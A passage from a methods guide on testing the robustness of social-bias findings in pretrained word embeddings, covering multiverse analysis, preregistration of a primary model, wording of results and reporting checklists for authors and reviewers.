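Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, find that such plots stay readable up to about 200 to 300 results. For larger analyses, they propose drawing the distribution of the results as a curve and shading the area below it to show how common each option is in each part of the distribution.

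They also measure the influence of each choice with a meta-regression, in which the results are the outcomes and the choices are the predictors. When every combination is present, as in the 40-result example, this amounts to comparing averages. The following averages are invented:

| Comparison | Average effect sizes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe / fastText | 1.28 / 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Web text / Wikipedia and news (GloVe and fastText only) | 1.10 / 1.06 | 0.04 |
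| First / second list of names | 1.14 / 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Cosines / ranks | 1.06 / 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Regression / matched lists | 1.07 / 1.01 | 0.06 |

The choice of algorithm affects the result most, followed by the choice of name list. The researcher should discuss these two choices in the main text and can leave the others to a supplement.

An average can hide the effect of a choice that matters only in combination with another. The average difference of 0.20 between the lists could come from a difference of 0.05 in four models and 0.80 in the lower-cased Wiki-Giga model. That would suggest that one list contains more names that are also ordinary words, so it helps to compare the lists within each model as well. The differences are best treated as descriptive and reported without p-values, because all 40 results use the same few models and names.

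The share of results that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that readers tend to think a common result is more likely to be correct. If 36 of the 40 results are positive, the claim does not have a 90% chance of being true, because the four negative results might all come from the only model suited to testing the claim.

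The direction of an estimate and its statistical significance can also give very different impressions. Krähmer and Young plotted 1,728 analyses of the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. The estimate was positive in 98.7% of the analyses but significant in only 2.1%. Reporting only the signs would make the claim look solid, so an embedding study also needs to show the size and uncertainty interval of each result.

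### Why indefensible options must stay out

A larger multiverse can be less informative than a smaller one. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) showed this in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, using simulated data in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, without asking whether each made sense. The median effect across the 1,216 results was 0.01, and only 27% were significant.

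They then kept only the options they could justify. They had not settled whether fatigue is a result of depression or one of its causes, so they analyzed six combinations under each answer. Under the correct answer, all six effects were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly below 0.20 because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. Under the wrong answer, the effects lay between −0.04 and 0.01. The large multiverse had obscured both a real effect and the one question on which the conclusion depended.

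Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices by whether the options are equivalent, one is better, or it is unknown which of these is true. Only equivalent options belong in the same multiverse analysis. A multiverse could include two carefully cleaned lists of common names, but not a file that lacks half the names or an analysis that ignores frequency when women's names are much rarer than men's.

It is harder to say whether different algorithms are equivalent. Linde and colleagues treated their text-classification algorithms as equivalent, but acknowledged that others could object. Nobody has shown which embedding algorithm measures social bias most accurately, so it is safer to plot GloVe, fastText and word2vec in separate panels than to average across them. Static and contextual models need separate analyses because the methods used on them, such as SC-WEAT for static models and FMAT for contextual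 ones, measure different things.

Including near-duplicate models can make a finding look more robust than it is. If a researcher used all four sizes of GloVe 6B and one fastText file, four of the five sets of results would come from the same training text and algorithm, so they would probably agree.

### Naming one primary model in advance

A researcher can name one model as primary and preregister the others as replications, as Bailey and colleagues did when they repeated their fastText analyses in GloVe. The primary model provides a clear result, and the replications test it against a standard set beforehand. Committing to this plan in advance also prevents a researcher from trying several models and publishing only the most convenient result. If there is no real association, the chance that at least one of five independent models gives a significant result at the 5% level is 23%. The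 chance is lower for related models, but still above 5%.

This approach is weak because the primary model may be unusual. A preregistered test in GloVe can find a racial association that the same test would not find in CBOW vectors trained on the same text, and preregistration would not reveal this. Preregistration also offers limited protection when the data are already public. Anyone can download a vector file and run a WEAT in minutes, so readers have to trust that the researcher didn't look first. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends multiverse analysis for existing data because reporting all defensible analyses leaves less room for selection.

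Researchers can still be selective when they use a multiverse. They decide what to include, and may leave a multiverse unreported if it doesn't support their main claim. Linde and colleagues therefore advise preregistering the multiverse's contents too.

The two approaches work well together. The researcher names a primary model, whose training text best fits the claim, and one or two replications that differ from it in known ways. The researcher reports these in full and puts the 40 results in a supplement. Rohrer and colleagues also consider this arrangement workable. If the claim concerns English in general and no model fits it better than the others, the multiverse belongs in the main text.

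### What each result allows a researcher to write

The table pairs five common outcomes with wording that the evidence supports. The figures in the last example are invented.

| Outcome | Example | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign and similar size everywhere | Career–family effect of 1.75 to 1.83 in three algorithms trained on Wikipedia (Lauscher and Glavaš) | "All three Wikipedia models associate men's names with careers and women's names with family, with effect sizes of about 1.8." |
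| Same sign, varying size | Link between AI and competence of 0.10 to 0.61 (Wang and colleagues) | "AI leans towards competence in both kinds of model. The strength of the association depends on the method and the dictionary." |
| Split by algorithm | Racial association on Wikipedia, clear in GloVe but not in CBOW or fastText (Lauscher and Glavaš) | "GloVe finds this association in Wikipedia, but CBOW and fastText do not. It is unclear which result reflects the text better." |
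| Split by corpus | Mathematics–arts effect in GloVe of 1.2 on Wikipedia and −0.2 on tweets (Lauscher and Glavaš) | "The association appears in the GloVe model of Wikipedia. The model of tweets provides no evidence of it." |
| Main effect holds, moderation does not | Gender gaps for White and Asian names of 0.04 and 0.01 in one model, and 0.04 and 0.04 in another | "Women's names lie closer to family words in both models. The smaller gap for Asian names appears in only one." |

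The researcher should define "similar size" before seeing the results, for example as effect sizes within 0.3 of each other. The measure must also be comparable across models, so raw gaps and Direct Bias should not be compared between models with different numbers of dimensions.

Researchers can use the wording in the last three rows only if they have tested the difference directly, which for a moderation effect means the three-way test. Without that test, they can write only that the result was clear in one model and uncertain in the other. If the models differ in both algorithm and training text, as GloVe 840B and Google News do, researchers can accurately describe the result only as a difference between two files.

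### A minimum checklist

These items suit any study that draws a conclusion about people or language from pretrained embeddings.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The claim in one sentence, and whether it concerns a file or a community | The claim determines which second model can test it. |
| The exact file name, download address and letter case | One label can fit several files. With an address, as in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, readers can identify the file even if the label is wrong. |
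| All word lists, and the words missing from each model | Missing names can change which members of a group the test represents. |
| Results from at least one other model, chosen before seeing them | A researcher who chooses afterwards can pick a model that agrees. |
| The gap, the spread and the effect size in each model, with intervals | An effect size alone can make a small gap look large. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also found that short word lists leave much uncertainty. |
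| How frequent the test words are | Frequency alone can produce an apparent bias. |
| A direct test of any difference between models | A significant and a nonsignificant result can be compatible. |

### A fuller checklist

A study whose main conclusion depends on embeddings should add these items, as far as they apply.

| What to add | Reason |
|---|---|
| A preregistered list of models, words and measures, with the difference that would count as disagreement | The researcher can't redefine success after seeing the results. |
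| All results of a small multiverse, including combinations that failed | Readers can see which choice matters and whether missing words affected one group more than another. |
| The score of every word in every model, as a data file | Others can run paired tests without rebuilding the study. |
| The number of distinct words, models and rows in each regression | Readers can spot standard errors that treat overlapping scores as independent. |
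| Results for randomly drawn subsets of the word lists | Mirzaev and colleagues suggest this because no list is the only correct one. |
| Results with each word left out in turn | A single ambiguous name can produce much of an effect. |
| Every group average behind a moderation effect, in cosines and in ranks | A change of scale can create or remove the effect. |
| A test with a known answer, such as flowers and insects | A model that fails it is poor evidence about social groups. |
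| Results at other published dimensionalities | A finding that appears at only one size is doubtful. |
| The dates and sources of the training text | Vectors from 2014 contain nothing about the AI chatbots of the 2020s, for example. |
| A comparison with surveys, ratings or reaction times | Models can agree because they share an error. |

### What a reviewer can ask for

When a manuscript uses only one pretrained model, a reviewer can reasonably ask for the same analysis in a second one. This analysis usually takes no more than a few hours if the word lists and code are ready. The reviewer should name an embedding file that suits the claim and explain the choice before anyone sees the result.

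The individual word scores and the list of missing words are also worth requesting, because they sometimes reveal a problem that a second model would share, such as a result that depends on one name. Asking for ten more models would add little, since most would be closely related to the first.

Some studies have no suitable second file of pretrained vectors. If researchers trained their own model on a unique archive, such as one town's newspapers, vectors trained on other text can't test a claim about that archive. The researchers can instead retrain the model with other random seeds, with resampled documents and with a second algorithm.

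If the authors can't or won't run another model, the reviewer can ask them to narrow the claim in the title and abstract as well as in the limitations section. For example, "English speakers associate women with family" would become "the GloVe 840B vectors associate women's names with family words". A conflicting result from a second model is not in itself a reason to reject the paper. Linde and colleagues argue that a multiverse analysis should identify the conditions under which a finding holds, weakens or reverses, and a paper that reports these conditions is more useful to later researchers than one that reports a single significant result.
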